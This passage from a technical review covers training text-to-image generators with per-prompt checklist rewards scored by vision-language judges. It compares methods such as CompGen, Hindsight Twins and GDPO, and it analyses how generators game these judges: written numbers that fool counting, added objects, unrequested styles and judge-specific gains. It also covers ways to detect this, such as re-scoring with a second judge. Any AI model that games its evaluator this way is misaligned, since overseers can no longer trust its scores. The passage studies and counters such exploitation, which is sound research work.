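Each pair records which picture scored higher, but not by how much, so a lead of one question counts the same as a lead of three. The second network can also make mistakes that the judge would not, and the generator may learn to exploit those too. When Jia and colleagues compared several networks for this role, the encoder of the generator SDXL worked better than CLIP or BLIP. It also takes the generator's compressed representation directly as input, which saves memory and time.

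### Training on GenEval's detector

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's checks as the reward. This training requires neither a decomposer nor a vision-language model judge. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%.

The test used the same detector and the same kinds of prompt as the reward. The result shows that reinforcement learning can make a generator pass these checks almost every time, but it is much weaker evidence that the generator became equally good at longer prompts or that people would accept 95% of its pictures. GenEval's detector also fails many correct pictures from recent generators, so part of the gain may come from drawing objects in a way the detector recognizes.

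Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3o-NEXT*, used Flow-GRPO's prompts and reward on a different type of generator, in which an autoregressive model produces 729 image tokens and a diffusion model turns them into a picture. They trained only the autoregressive model. Its token probabilities are known exactly, so the method doesn't need to add noise to the sampling, and developers can reuse software built for language models.

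The table compares the trained generator, which has about 3 billion parameters, with Qwen-Image, which has 27 billion:

| GenEval skill | BLIP3o-NEXT after training on GenEval | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 95% | 92% |
| Counting | 88% | 89% |
| Position | 92% | 76% |
| Attribute binding | 79% | 77% |
| Overall | 91% | 87% |

Most of the lead comes from GenEval's position category, where a generator can satisfy the simple rule by learning to place two objects well apart. Attribute binding remained the weakest skill even though the reward covered it directly.

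The comparison includes no GenEval score for BLIP3o-NEXT before reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much that training contributed. The training reward rose steadily, and Chen and colleagues show examples in which objects and text improved, but the test again used the same checker as the reward. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in this field is designing the reward, not the learning algorithm, and the need for independent tests supports that view.

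### Separate questions compared with one question

CompGen, the method of Wang and colleagues, provides a more direct test of whether separate questions help. It reverses the usual order by choosing the concepts first and writing the prompt afterwards:

1. A program samples a scene graph, which is a list of objects with their attributes and the relations between them.
2. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turns the graph into a prompt, with instructions to include everything in it and add nothing.
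3. A program writes yes/no questions from the same graph, covering objects, counts, attributes and relations.
4. The vision-language model LLaVA-v1.6-13B gives the probability of "yes" for each question about the picture, and the reward is the average of these probabilities.

This order prevents decomposers' common fault of leaving out a concept that is in the graph, because the questions come directly from the list of concepts. Averaging probabilities also avoids many ties, since two pictures that pass the same questions usually get slightly different rewards.

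The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 10,000 such prompts, with 12 pictures per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same generator on VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, with the same judge. These are the results as percentages:

| Benchmark | What checks the pictures | Before training | One question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Object detector | 42.1 | 44.0 | 53.9 |
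| DPG-Bench | Question answering | 62.2 | 73.4 | 78.7 |
| TIFA | Question answering | 78.7 | 80.2 | 85.7 |
| DSG | Question answering | 61.6 | 73.2 | 77.2 |
| T2I-CompBench, complex prompts | Question answering, detector and CLIPScore | 29.9 | 36.4 | 37.7 |
| Average | | 54.9 | 61.4 | 66.6 |

Training with separate questions scored 5.2 points higher on average than training with the single question. The largest difference, 9.9 points, was on GenEval, which checks images with a detector, the method least like the reward. This is the strongest evidence in the comparison, because a generator that had only learned to raise LLaVA's scores would have been unlikely to improve there. CompGen's prompts and questions also came from its own scene graphs, not from the benchmarks, although three of the five benchmarks use a similar question-and-answer format.

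The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that one question about the whole prompt often agrees with people better than separate questions do, but the two tests measure different abilities. Agreement with people depends partly on recognizing that one prompt's pictures are worse than another's, whereas GRPO compares only pictures made for the same prompt. When every picture has at least one error, the answer to "does this figure show the whole prompt?" may be a fairly confident "no" for all of them, but separate questions can still show which pictures have fewer errors.

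CompGen also raised the average score of SimpleAR, an autoregressive generator with 0.5 billion parameters, from 63.7% to 71.3%. SimpleAR's score on GenEval, an independent checker, rose from 53.0% to 63.2%, so the gain there was not limited to diffusion models. Both generators are weak by current standards and had many simple errors left to fix, so a recent generator would probably gain less.

Wang and colleagues also say that training did not reduce visual quality, but they support this with example pictures, not with human ratings.

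### How the judge and the prompts affect the result

The choice of judge mattered more than whether it was asked one question or many, and a weak judge can cancel most of the benefit of a good list of questions. When the questions were asked separately, the average score was 66.6% with LLaVA-v1.6-13B, 64.4% with the older LLaVA-v1.5-13B and 57.2% with InstructBLIP. The generator trained with InstructBLIP scored 42.0% on GenEval, no better than before training, and its TIFA score fell from 78.7% to 76.3%.

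The version trained with InstructBLIP had the highest score on T2I-CompBench, at 39.2%, but did poorly everywhere else. InstructBLIP is related to the BLIP model that checks attributes in T2I-CompBench. Shared mistakes may therefore have inflated this score, as they may have for CoMat, but one result is not enough to establish this.

The prompts mattered even more. CompGen defines the difficulty of a scene graph with $O$ objects, $A$ attributes and $R$ relations as

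$$D = O \times \max\left(1, \frac{A}{O}\right) \times \max\left(1, \frac{R}{O}\right)$$

If each cup counts separately, the example prompt has five objects, five attributes and four relations, so its difficulty is 5. Giving every object a second attribute would raise it to 10.

Sampling graphs of a chosen difficulty is hard because most random graphs are too easy or too difficult. The program starts with a few objects and repeatedly adds or removes an attribute or relation. It always accepts a change that brings the difficulty closer to the target range, and sometimes accepts one that moves it further away, with a probability that falls over time. Accepting some of these worse changes helps it reach a greater variety of graphs. For the hardest range, the method succeeded in 91.5% of attempts and found 130 different combinations of object, attribute and relation counts. A version that accepted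 only improvements succeeded in 84.1% of attempts and found 37 combinations.

The main run spread its prompts evenly over difficulties 1 to 10. When the researchers trained on the same number of prompts from a narrower range, the generator became worse than it had been before training:

| Training prompts | Average over five benchmarks | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 42.1% |
| Difficulties 1 to 3 | 40.9% | 30.2% |
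| Difficulties 8 to 10 | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| Difficulties 1 to 10 | 66.6% | 53.9% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that easy prompts do not prepare the generator for complex ones, and that training only on hard prompts makes it forget earlier skills. The first explanation is incomplete, because a lack of preparation would leave the generator's performance unchanged, so training on easy prompts must also have damaged an existing ability. These runs show that training with a checklist reward can sharply reduce faithfulness on other prompts, even with a penalty for drifting from the original generator.

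The order of the prompts had a smaller effect. Training in random order reached 52.1% on GenEval, while gradually shifting from easy to hard prompts reached 54.6% after 500 steps. Accuracy then began to decline, so stopping at the right time may matter as much as the order.

### Training on real users' prompts

*Arena-T2I Hard* tested a checklist reward on newer generators and on prompts from real users. Two of its runs used the fraction of faithfulness questions passed as the only reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved by about 8% on this score after 1,000 steps, and FLUX.1-dev by 6.8% after 1,250. These are relative changes, so a generator that started with 70% of its questions right would reach about 76% after an 8% rise, which would fix roughly one in five of its errors.

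The test prompts were new to the generators, but they came from the same website as the training prompts, and the same decomposer wrote their questions. The judge also appears to have been the same. In a separate test against a human annotator, this judge missed up to a fifth of the faults, so some of the measured improvement could come from faults it fails to detect. A gain of a few points is small enough for this to matter.

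Neither run made the pictures more attractive according to the preference scores. PickScore and HPSv3 did not rise on Stable Diffusion, and PickScore fell by 2.5% on FLUX.1-dev. Even a small percentage drop can matter because PickScore values lie in a narrow range. If the average started near 22, a typical value, it fell by about 0.55, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would choose the original generator's picture about 63% of the time. PickScore predicts people's choices imperfectly, and this estimate doesn't measure which picture is more faithful.

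Human comparisons could have settled the question, but the study's do not include these two runs. Its tests on the 310 hard prompts, which Gemini 3 Flash judged, also leave them out. The runs therefore show that a generator can learn to pass more of a checklist's questions on new prompts, but not how much of the gain a person would notice.

### Flat checklists and mixed rewards

RubricRL, another method from 2025, also trains on questions written for each prompt, but it puts questions about content and looks in one list, with no dependencies between questions. *Arena-T2I Hard* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its own version of this method. The lists averaged 15.5 questions and included both whether a cat was red and whether it had proper anatomy.

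Gemini 3 Flash then compared pictures from different trained versions for 1,000 new prompts. This test is more independent than the checklist score because it used neither the training judge nor the training questions. A version trained on questions about content and looks, with dependencies, won 54.0% of comparisons against the RubricRL version. The researchers credit the dependency rule, but the winning version also had different decomposer instructions and nearly twice as many questions, so the comparison does not isolate the rule's effect.

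A cleaner test compared two versions that differed only in the dependency rule, both of which also used PickScore as a reward. The version without the rule won 45.8% of comparisons. This suggests that marking dependent questions as failed helps in training, but the difference is small enough that repeating the training could change it noticeably.

The RubricRL version lost overall to the researchers' preferred version, which combined a dependency-aware checklist with PickScore, but it won 54.8% of comparisons on faithfulness. That figure is rough because the researchers got it by searching for keywords in Gemini's written explanations, and 30% to 40% of the explanations could not be classified this way. The RubricRL version was a reconstruction, not the original system, and human voters did not compare it with the other versions.

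Other systems use concept checks as one reward among several, which makes the effect of the checks harder to measure. T2I-R1, also from 2025, combines different kinds of reward and trains an autoregressive model to reason in text before generating an image. Any improvement could therefore come from the reasoning, the checks or the other rewards.

*WeLM-Image* (2026), from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, applies the idea to a generator designed for a large consumer service. For generating pictures from text, it combines a rubric for prompt alignment with rewards for looks, text rendering and naturalness. For editing pictures, it uses a checklist written for each instruction, covering the requested change, the parts that should stay the same and visual quality. The reward for an edit also depends on whether the picture follows the instruction at all, so an attractive picture that ignores the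 request should not score well.

The developers train generation and editing separately, then combine the results through distillation, training one model to imitate the predictions of others. The final model ranks first among the open generators they tested on two text-to-image benchmarks, PRISM-Bench and Qwen-Image-Bench. These rankings reflect the model's architecture, data and every stage of its training, so they don't show how much the rubric contributed.

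## How generators exploit concept checks

An exploit is a way of making pictures that earns a high reward without giving people what the reward stands for. A checklist reward leaves room for exploits when the judge answers a question wrongly, when a question fails to rule out something the prompt excludes, and when no question covers something people care about. For "three red cups and a blue plate on a wooden table", these exploits might look like this:

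| Type of exploit | Picture | Judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | Two red cups and a sign with the word "three" | Wrong, because the judge accepts that there are three cups |
| Excess evidence | Three red cups and five blue plates | Right, but no question limits the number of plates |
| Unchecked property | Everything in the prompt, but one cup melts into the table | Right, but no question covers the cup's shape |

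Published experiments include a case of each type, but the evidence that the reward caused the fault is much stronger for some cases than for others.

### False evidence

In the clearest case, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that asked for a particular number of animals, using the vision-language model LLaVA to provide the reward. The generator learned to raise the reward by writing the number in the picture. One image shows eight turtles below the text "sixx ttutttas".

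The researchers call this a typographic attack, a term from earlier research for text in a picture that misleads a vision model. Adding a few letter-like marks was probably easier for the generator than removing two turtles, because the marks change only a small part of the picture, while removing turtles changes its whole layout. The marks worked even though the spelling was wrong.

LLaVA's reward rated how well the image matched the whole prompt, so writing the number in the image did not strictly exploit a concept check. A separate question about the count might not have prevented it, because a judge asked "are there exactly six turtles?" would see the same text. An object detector that counts boxes would be harder to mislead with writing, though a generator might learn to draw other shapes that the detector counts as turtles. Today's judges read text far better than LLaVA did in 2023,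 which could make them more likely either to notice that the number is only written down or to rely on it.

Black and colleagues give examples of this exploit but don't report how often it occurred. They took their main examples from the last version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate. This is a sensible way to choose a usable generator, but it means the main examples predate the worst exploits. They note that no general method prevents such exploits, and cite earlier research suggesting that a drift penalty may do little more than stopping early would.

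### Excess evidence

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, using the recipe from *Arena-T2I Hard*. The recipe combines a preference score with a checklist. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a forgotten cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table.

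Ban and colleagues suggest that the checklist encourages such additions because an extra object can make a requested concept easier to recognize. A judge may not reliably recognize a faint shape in steam as a toy, but it will easily recognize a wooden horse. Adding the horse makes a "yes" more likely for the question "are there children's toys?", which doesn't require the toys to be made of steam.

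The explanation is plausible, but one picture can't establish it. The preference score may have contributed too, since the same researchers found that training on a preference score alone added generic decoration. One test would be to erase the horse and have the judge answer the questions again. If the answer about toys changed to "no", the horse had raised the checklist score, but if every answer stayed the same, it hadn't.

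The error may also come partly from the decomposer. Its instructions limited it to questions about what the prompt mentions or implies, and the word "only" in the prompt implies that no toy should be solid. The question "are all the toys made of steam?" would therefore have followed the instructions and detected the error.

### Properties that no question covers

Hong and colleagues, all at UCLA, provide the most detailed study of what happens to properties that a reward ignores. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive generator with about 1 billion parameters, in four separate runs with these rewards:

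- HPS, the human preference score HPSv2.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches a picture for objects named in text.
- A vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, answering yes or no.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

Only Grounding DINO checks each object separately. The yes/no judge also measures faithfulness, but it gives one answer for the whole prompt. Each run lasted three passes through the training prompts, or about 3,000 steps, while the researchers tracked eight measures of faithfulness and quality.

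Each run mainly improved the measures closest to its own reward. Training on Grounding DINO or the yes/no judge raised that reward, but scores fell on HPS, on an aesthetic-rating predictor and on DeQA, a quality measure. Training on HPS made images look better but less faithful to their prompts, and the run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run.

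HPS made the pictures vivid and oversaturated, even when combined with Grounding DINO. The two faithfulness rewards led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. This makes sense for a detector, because a large object on a plain background is easy to find and a detailed setting adds nothing to the reward.

With every reward, the researchers also found pictures with badly formed parts, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same prompt, but people had labelled one as sound and the other as flawed. The table shows how often each reward model gave the sound picture the higher score:

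| Reward model | Sound picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned yes/no judge | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA, another quality measure | 80 | 0 | 122 |

The two faithfulness rewards scored both pictures equally in 71% and 74% of pairs. For one pair, made for "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Grounding DINO gave both pictures 1.0 and the yes/no judge gave both 0. Such ties may be correct, since a detector can accurately find a bird and a pair of scissors in both pictures even if the scissors in one have three blades. But in a GRPO group, pictures with equal rewards have equal advantages, so training does not favor the picture without the defect.

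HPS and DeQA did about as well as guessing at identifying the flawed picture in each pair. The fall in DeQA scores during training is therefore poor evidence that distortions became more common. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA scored the flawed picture higher in most pairs, so a developer who used either to guard against distortion could have made the distortion worse.

These results explain why training didn't remove the distortions, but they don't show that training caused them. Janus-Pro-1B is a weak generator and probably distorted many objects before training. The finding that every reward led to distorted parts rests mainly on inspecting pictures. Scores from ArtifactReward, a detector Hong and colleagues built for such flaws, didn't improve meaningfully in any run, as one would also expect if the distortions had been there from the start and stayed.

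The study's own benchmark results complicate the claim further. On WISE, whose prompts often require some general knowledge, GPT-4o rated how consistent the pictures were with the prompt and how realistic they looked. The researchers repeated the training on a version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
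| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Yes/no judge | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o rated the small generator's pictures as more realistic after training with each of the four rewards. Its realism ratings fell only for the larger generator when trained with HPS alone or Grounding DINO alone, perhaps because that generator's pictures were better to begin with. GPT-4o may also overlook distorted limbs, as other judges do, so human counts of distorted pictures before and after training would be much better evidence.

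When CoMat trained a generator on caption likelihood alone, the generator produced misshapen swans. The swans are a stronger example of this type of exploit, because the researchers also measured a drop in quality from the original generator.

### Re-scoring with a second judge

Some exploits are too subtle to find by looking at a few pictures. A generator might learn to draw plates with glossy rims that make them especially easy for one judge to recognize, or napkins that only this judge misclassifies as plates. The score would rise, but part of the gain would be specific to that judge.

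Re-scoring with a second judge can reveal whether a generator has exploited the first. The second judge, preferably from a different family of models, answers the same questions about the same pictures, from both the original and the trained generator, and a program combines its answers in the same way as the first judge's. If the score rises by 10 points with the first judge and 9 with the second, most of the gain is probably real. If it rises by 10 with the first but only 1 with the second, the generator has probably learned something peculiar to the first judge.

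*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* applies this test to a training method called Hindsight Twins, which uses a critic's written corrections instead of a reward. Suppose a user asks for "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three. The method works as follows:

1. The critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, identifies the error and rewrites the prompt as a fuller description with a gap where the number belongs.
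2. A program fills the gap once with "four" and once with "three". The two descriptions are otherwise identical, even if the critic has added a mossy log and a sunset.
3. The generator predicts how to denoise the picture under each description. The difference between the predictions should reflect mainly the change from three monkeys to four.
4. Training moves the generator's prediction for the user's own prompt in the direction of this difference.

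Let $v(\cdot)$ be the prediction for a given text, $c$ the user's prompt, $r$ the description with "four" and $\tilde r$ the one with "three". At noise level $\sigma$, the training target is

$$v^* = v(c) + 2\lambda\sigma\left[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The factor $\sigma$ gives it more weight at high noise, when the layout forms.

The researchers compared this with two simpler methods. One trains the generator to imitate its own prediction for the full rewritten prompt. The other, the cross-author pair, contrasts the rewritten prompt with the user's prompt edited to match the faulty picture ("three brown monkeys"). If $h$ is this edited prompt, the contrast is

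$$v(r) - v(h) = \left[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\right] + \left[v(\tilde r) - v(h)\right]$$

The first bracket is the correction to the number. The second bracket compares two descriptions of the same three monkeys, one in the critic's words and one in the user's, so it contains only what the critic added.

The main judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, which belongs to the same family as the critic and might share its mistakes. The second was InternVL3.5-38B. The table gives each method's gain over the original generator on GenEval 2, in points, with the main judge's figure first:

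| Training method | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rewritten prompt | +0.9, +1.1 | +1.8, +3.4 | −3.5, −4.4 |
| Cross-author pair | +8.0, +6.1 | +9.5, +10.4 | +3.8, +4.9 |
| Hindsight Twins | +10.8, +8.8 | +11.1, +12.5 | +1.9, +3.0 |

Both judges rank the methods in the same order for each generator, and the large gains remain with the second judge. GenEval's object detector provides a third check. With Hindsight Twins, the GenEval score rose from 73.9 to 77.3 on Qwen-Image-2512, from 67.3 to 74.1 on Stable Diffusion and from 76.4 to 77.5 on FLUX.2-klein.

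Gains should be compared here rather than raw scores, because the two judges score the same model differently. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the original Qwen-Image-2512 a score of 33.9, while InternVL3.5-38B gave it 50.4. If a developer reported the first judge's score before training and the second judge's score after, the generator would appear to gain 16.5 points even if training had changed nothing.

The agreement is good evidence for these methods but much weaker evidence about checklist rewards. Hindsight Twins uses the critic's corrections and doesn't optimize the critic's score, so training is less likely to push the generator toward pictures that the critic misjudges. The same paper also reports training Qwen-Image-2512 with the fraction of questions passed as the reward. With one picture per prompt, the score didn't rise under either judge, so there was no gain to test. A run with four pictures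 per prompt scored 11.0 points below Hindsight Twins.

For a clear comparison, a second judge also has to answer the same questions. Black and colleagues trained a generator on ImageReward and tested it with an aesthetic predictor. The predictor's score for the prompt "four wolves in the park" eventually dropped, which they treat as a sign of excessive training. But the predictor measures visual appeal, so it can't show whether the number of wolves was right.

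Judges can disagree about whether training helped. Ban and colleagues trained another open generator, Ideogram 4, with a checklist, a preference score learned from about 5 million votes, and a reward for correct text. In comparisons of 1,000 pairs of pictures, the trained version beat the original 40.1% of the time when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge and 57.9% when GPT-5.4 was. When PickScore was used as the preference score instead, the trained version won 52.4% with Gemini and 45.1% with GPT-5.4. Relying on one judge is therefore risky, although these were overall choices between pictures, which leave more room for disagreement than a question about a plate.

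### Unrequested styles that no judge checks

Two judges with the same questions share the same omissions, such as the lack of any question about lighting in the sunset experiment described earlier. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, the researchers repeated that experiment with cold light and the look of vintage film, and had InternVL3.5-38B check separately for each style. The table gives the GenEval 2 score from the main judge, followed by how often the added style appeared:

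| Generator and added style | Original generator | Cross-author pair | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, sunset | 31.8, 1.4% | 37.6, 98.6% | 49.3, 1.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, cold light | 19.6, 7.2% | 24.0, 57.3% | 22.7, 7.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, vintage film | 19.6, 2.6% | 11.4, 99.9% | 31.2, 2.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein, vintage film | 23.5, 3.8% | 28.5, 94.2% | 24.4, 2.7% |

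The last row is the most worrying because the highest-scoring version of FLUX.2-klein made almost every picture look like an old photograph. A developer who chose by score alone would have picked it. The Qwen-Image-2512 scores come from training prompts, so they probably overstate the gains on new prompts.

The vintage look shows that a checklist score can rise while nearly every picture changes in a way nobody asked for. It isn't strictly reward hacking, because the look earned no reward and reached the generator through the critic's descriptions.

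The effect also occurs without special instructions. With the ordinary critic, the cross-author pair reduced the share of plain backgrounds on Stable Diffusion from 62% to 50%, because the critic tended to add scenery. Hindsight Twins raised the share from 62% to 76%, and to 83% after three more rounds of training. This rise of 14 to 21 points is a drift toward plain backgrounds, although the researchers describe it as preserving clean ones. Hong and colleagues found similarly simple scenes after training on a detector. Plain backgrounds may be harmless for GenEval 2's prompts, which mostly concern objects, but users who ask for a busy scene, such as a market, might notice them.

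### Telling an exploit from other problems

A generator's score can rise while its pictures get worse even if it has not found an exploit. The judge may have been just as inaccurate before training, the generator may have lost a skill, or improving one quality may worsen another.

Judge errors become exploitation when training makes them more common. The judge described earlier accepts a share $a = 0.97$ of the correct details and a share $b = 0.17$ of the faulty ones, so if 70% of the details are right, the average score is 0.73. If training raises the score to 0.80 and the judge's error rates stay the same, about 79% of the details are now right. But the score would also be 0.80 if the generator still got only 70% right and the judge now accepted 40% of the faults instead of 17%.

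Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. They would need people to label pictures from before and after training, and could then calculate $a$ and $b$ for each set. A rise in $b$ is a direct sign that the generator is producing false evidence. A rise in $a$ is more benign, since it means that the generator draws correct objects in a way the judge recognizes more often.

Random errors do much less damage. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* replaced a quarter of the critic's corrections with ones written for other prompts, and Stable Diffusion's score after training with Hindsight Twins fell only from 30.9 to 30.4. Replacing half lowered it to 28.4, still well above the original 19.6.

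Forgetting is a likely explanation when a generator loses a skill that the reward doesn't measure. Ban and colleagues found that their training could seriously damage Ideogram 4's ability to write text in pictures, and added a reward for text to all the runs they report. Researchers could test whether the original reward caused the damage by comparing its scores for pictures made from the same prompt. If pictures with garbled text scored higher than those with correct text, training was favouring garbled text, but if the scores were about equal, the generator was probably forgetting.

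The same researchers examined 205 cases in which a trained FLUX.2-dev had lost to the original. The recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had requested and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style, such as that of the illustrator Elsa Beskow. The researchers treat both as exploits of the preference score and block them with vetoes. Forgetting alone doesn't easily explain the unrequested text, since losing the ability to render text wouldn't obviously make a generator add more of it. But an audit of failures doesn't show how often the original generator made the same mistakes.

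The cartoon style that appeared when Black and colleagues trained on LLaVA's descriptions could be an exploit or a side effect. Comparing LLaVA's rewards for cartoons and photographs that people judged equally faithful would help show which.

A trade-off is legitimate if faithfulness really improves and people would accept what they lose. After FLUX.2-dev was trained on faithfulness questions alone, its pictures won only 36.6% of comparisons with the original model's according to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 36.7% according to GPT-5.4. These figures are so close that a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain them. Ban and colleagues also report that the trained generator washed out detail and dropped requested styles and scenery. Losing unrequested detail could be acceptable if the objects are right, but losing requested scenery is itself a failure of faithfulness. To tell an acceptable trade-off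 from a failure, people would need to judge both faithfulness and overall preference for the same pictures.

### Whether separate checks are harder to game

The main argument for separate checks is that one quality can't substitute for another. Beautiful lighting can make up for a missing plate in a preference score, but it doesn't change the correct answer to "is there a plate?". A generator can earn credit for the plate only by drawing one or by making an image in which the judge wrongly detects one. Researchers can also use the separate answers to decide which images to inspect. If the score for counting rises sharply, they can check those images for written numbers.

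Some evidence supports this. In the training runs by Wang and colleagues, asking separate questions led to larger gains on GenEval's independent detector than asking one question about the whole prompt. Hong and colleagues' HPS run began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, while they report no such collapse for Grounding DINO over about 3,000. The second comparison involves only one run for each reward, and a reward can also fail slowly.

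However, each added question also gives the generator another possible error to exploit. If each question had an independent 5% chance of containing an exploitable error, a list of 18 would contain at least one about 60% of the time. When the reward is the fraction of questions passed, the generator gains from each error separately, so it doesn't have to mislead the judge on every question. Dependencies between questions can make a single error more valuable. In the cups example, if the judge mistakes a napkin for a blue plate, the generator gets credit for the plate, its colour and its position, which make up three of the nine points.

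With an all-or-nothing reward, a generator would gain nothing from a single false answer if its picture still failed another question. But most groups would then provide no training signal, as discussed earlier, so developers can't easily use this reward to fix the problem.

Separate checks miss any fault they don't test for, and a single score can do better on these faults. ImageReward, which was trained on human rankings, scored the unflawed picture higher in 133 of the 202 pairs, while Grounding DINO did so in 46. The advantage depends on the particular score, since HPS was also trained on human rankings but did little better than guessing. Adding questions about distorted limbs or vintage film would help with those faults, but only after someone had noticed them.

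## Combining rewards and blocking known exploits

A preference score can be higher for an image that has better lighting but lacks the plate the prompt asked for, while an image can pass a checklist even if its cup appears to be melting. Developers often train on both kinds of reward because each catches some faults the other misses. Some also add detectors for particular exploits. How the rewards are combined matters, because simply adding them together can leave one with almost no influence.

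### Why a plain sum lets one reward dominate

The simplest method multiplies each reward by a weight $w_k$, adds the results and normalizes the total within each GRPO group. Let $A_k$ be the advantage that a picture would get from reward $k$ alone, $\sigma_k$ the standard deviation of that reward within the group, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. The picture's advantage is then

$$A = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma}\,A_k$$

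A reward's influence therefore depends on its spread as well as its weight. The table shows four pictures of the cups and plate with equal weights and invented PickScore values:

| Picture | Checklist | PickScore | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1.00 | 22 | +0.22 | +1.15 |
| Two cups, dull lighting | 0.89 | 21 | −1.53 | −1.18 |
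| Plastic table | 0.89 | 22 | +0.04 | +0.23 |
| No plate, beautiful lighting | 0.67 | 23 | +1.27 | −0.19 |

The checklist scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 and the PickScore scores 0.71, so PickScore counts almost six times as much when the two are added. Training on the sum favours the picture without the plate over the correct one.

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) prevents this by normalizing each reward within the group before adding them:

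$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

The correct picture now ranks clearly first, as the last column shows. A developer could instead multiply the checklist score by six, but the right multiplier differs between prompts and changes during training.

GDPO still has the normalization weakness that Pref-GRPO was meant to address, so tiny gaps in PickScore could count as much as the missing plate.

### Training on a checklist and PickScore together

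*Arena-T2I Hard* used GDPO to train FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and the dependency-aware checklist, weighted equally. After 1,250 steps, faithfulness had risen by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone had raised faithfulness by only 6.8%, so adding PickScore seems to have improved faithfulness too. This may be because the judge recognizes well-rendered objects more easily. However, the comparison has only one run per setup, so part of the difference may be chance.

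Scores from a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also improved. On the 310 hard prompts, the combined rewards raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.446 to 0.529 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's from 0.328 to 0.405. Training on a weighted sum of four general-purpose scores (PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward) resulted in only 0.461 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.322 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Combining rewards seems to help mainly when they measure different things.

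Human voters also preferred the Stable Diffusion version trained on both PickScore and the checklist. It won 56.2% of votes against the version trained on PickScore alone and 70.2% against the version trained on the four scores.

The evidence for GDPO itself is much weaker. In a direct test on Stable Diffusion, GDPO beat the plain sum in only 51.3% of Gemini's comparisons, which could easily be chance. It won only 42.8% on faithfulness, though that figure comes from the same rough keyword search as before. Based on the formula for the plain sum, one possible explanation is that the checklist had the wider spread in that run, so normalizing the rewards separately reduced the checklist's influence.

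### A reward for malformed objects

Neither PickScore nor a checklist reliably detects a bent racket or a third arm. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to cover such faults. It uses an unmodified vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an instruction that a program improves automatically:

1. The first instruction asks whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts, meaning visible flaws from the generation process.
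2. The model answers this for about 200 generated pictures, some sound and some flawed.
3. A language model reads a sample of the wrong answers, criticizes the instruction and writes new versions.
4. The program keeps the versions that give the correct answers the highest probability, then repeats the process.

One resulting instruction tells the model to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes":

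$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

In the test with 202 pairs of sound and flawed pictures, ArtifactReward scored the sound picture higher in 161 pairs, the flawed picture higher in 39, and both the same in 2. Counting each tie as half correct gives an accuracy of 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the next best. The 80% may be optimistic, because Hong and colleagues do not clearly separate the pictures used for tuning from those used for testing.

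They then added ArtifactReward to their earlier training runs. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for the version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters, without and with ArtifactReward:

| Other training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.416, 0.426 | 0.475, 0.661 | 0.653, 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445, 0.447 | 0.517, 0.630 | 0.544, 0.547 |
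| Yes/no judge | 0.442, 0.467 | 0.580, 0.636 | 0.598, 0.584 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.478, 0.478 | 0.570, 0.647 | 0.676, 0.588 |

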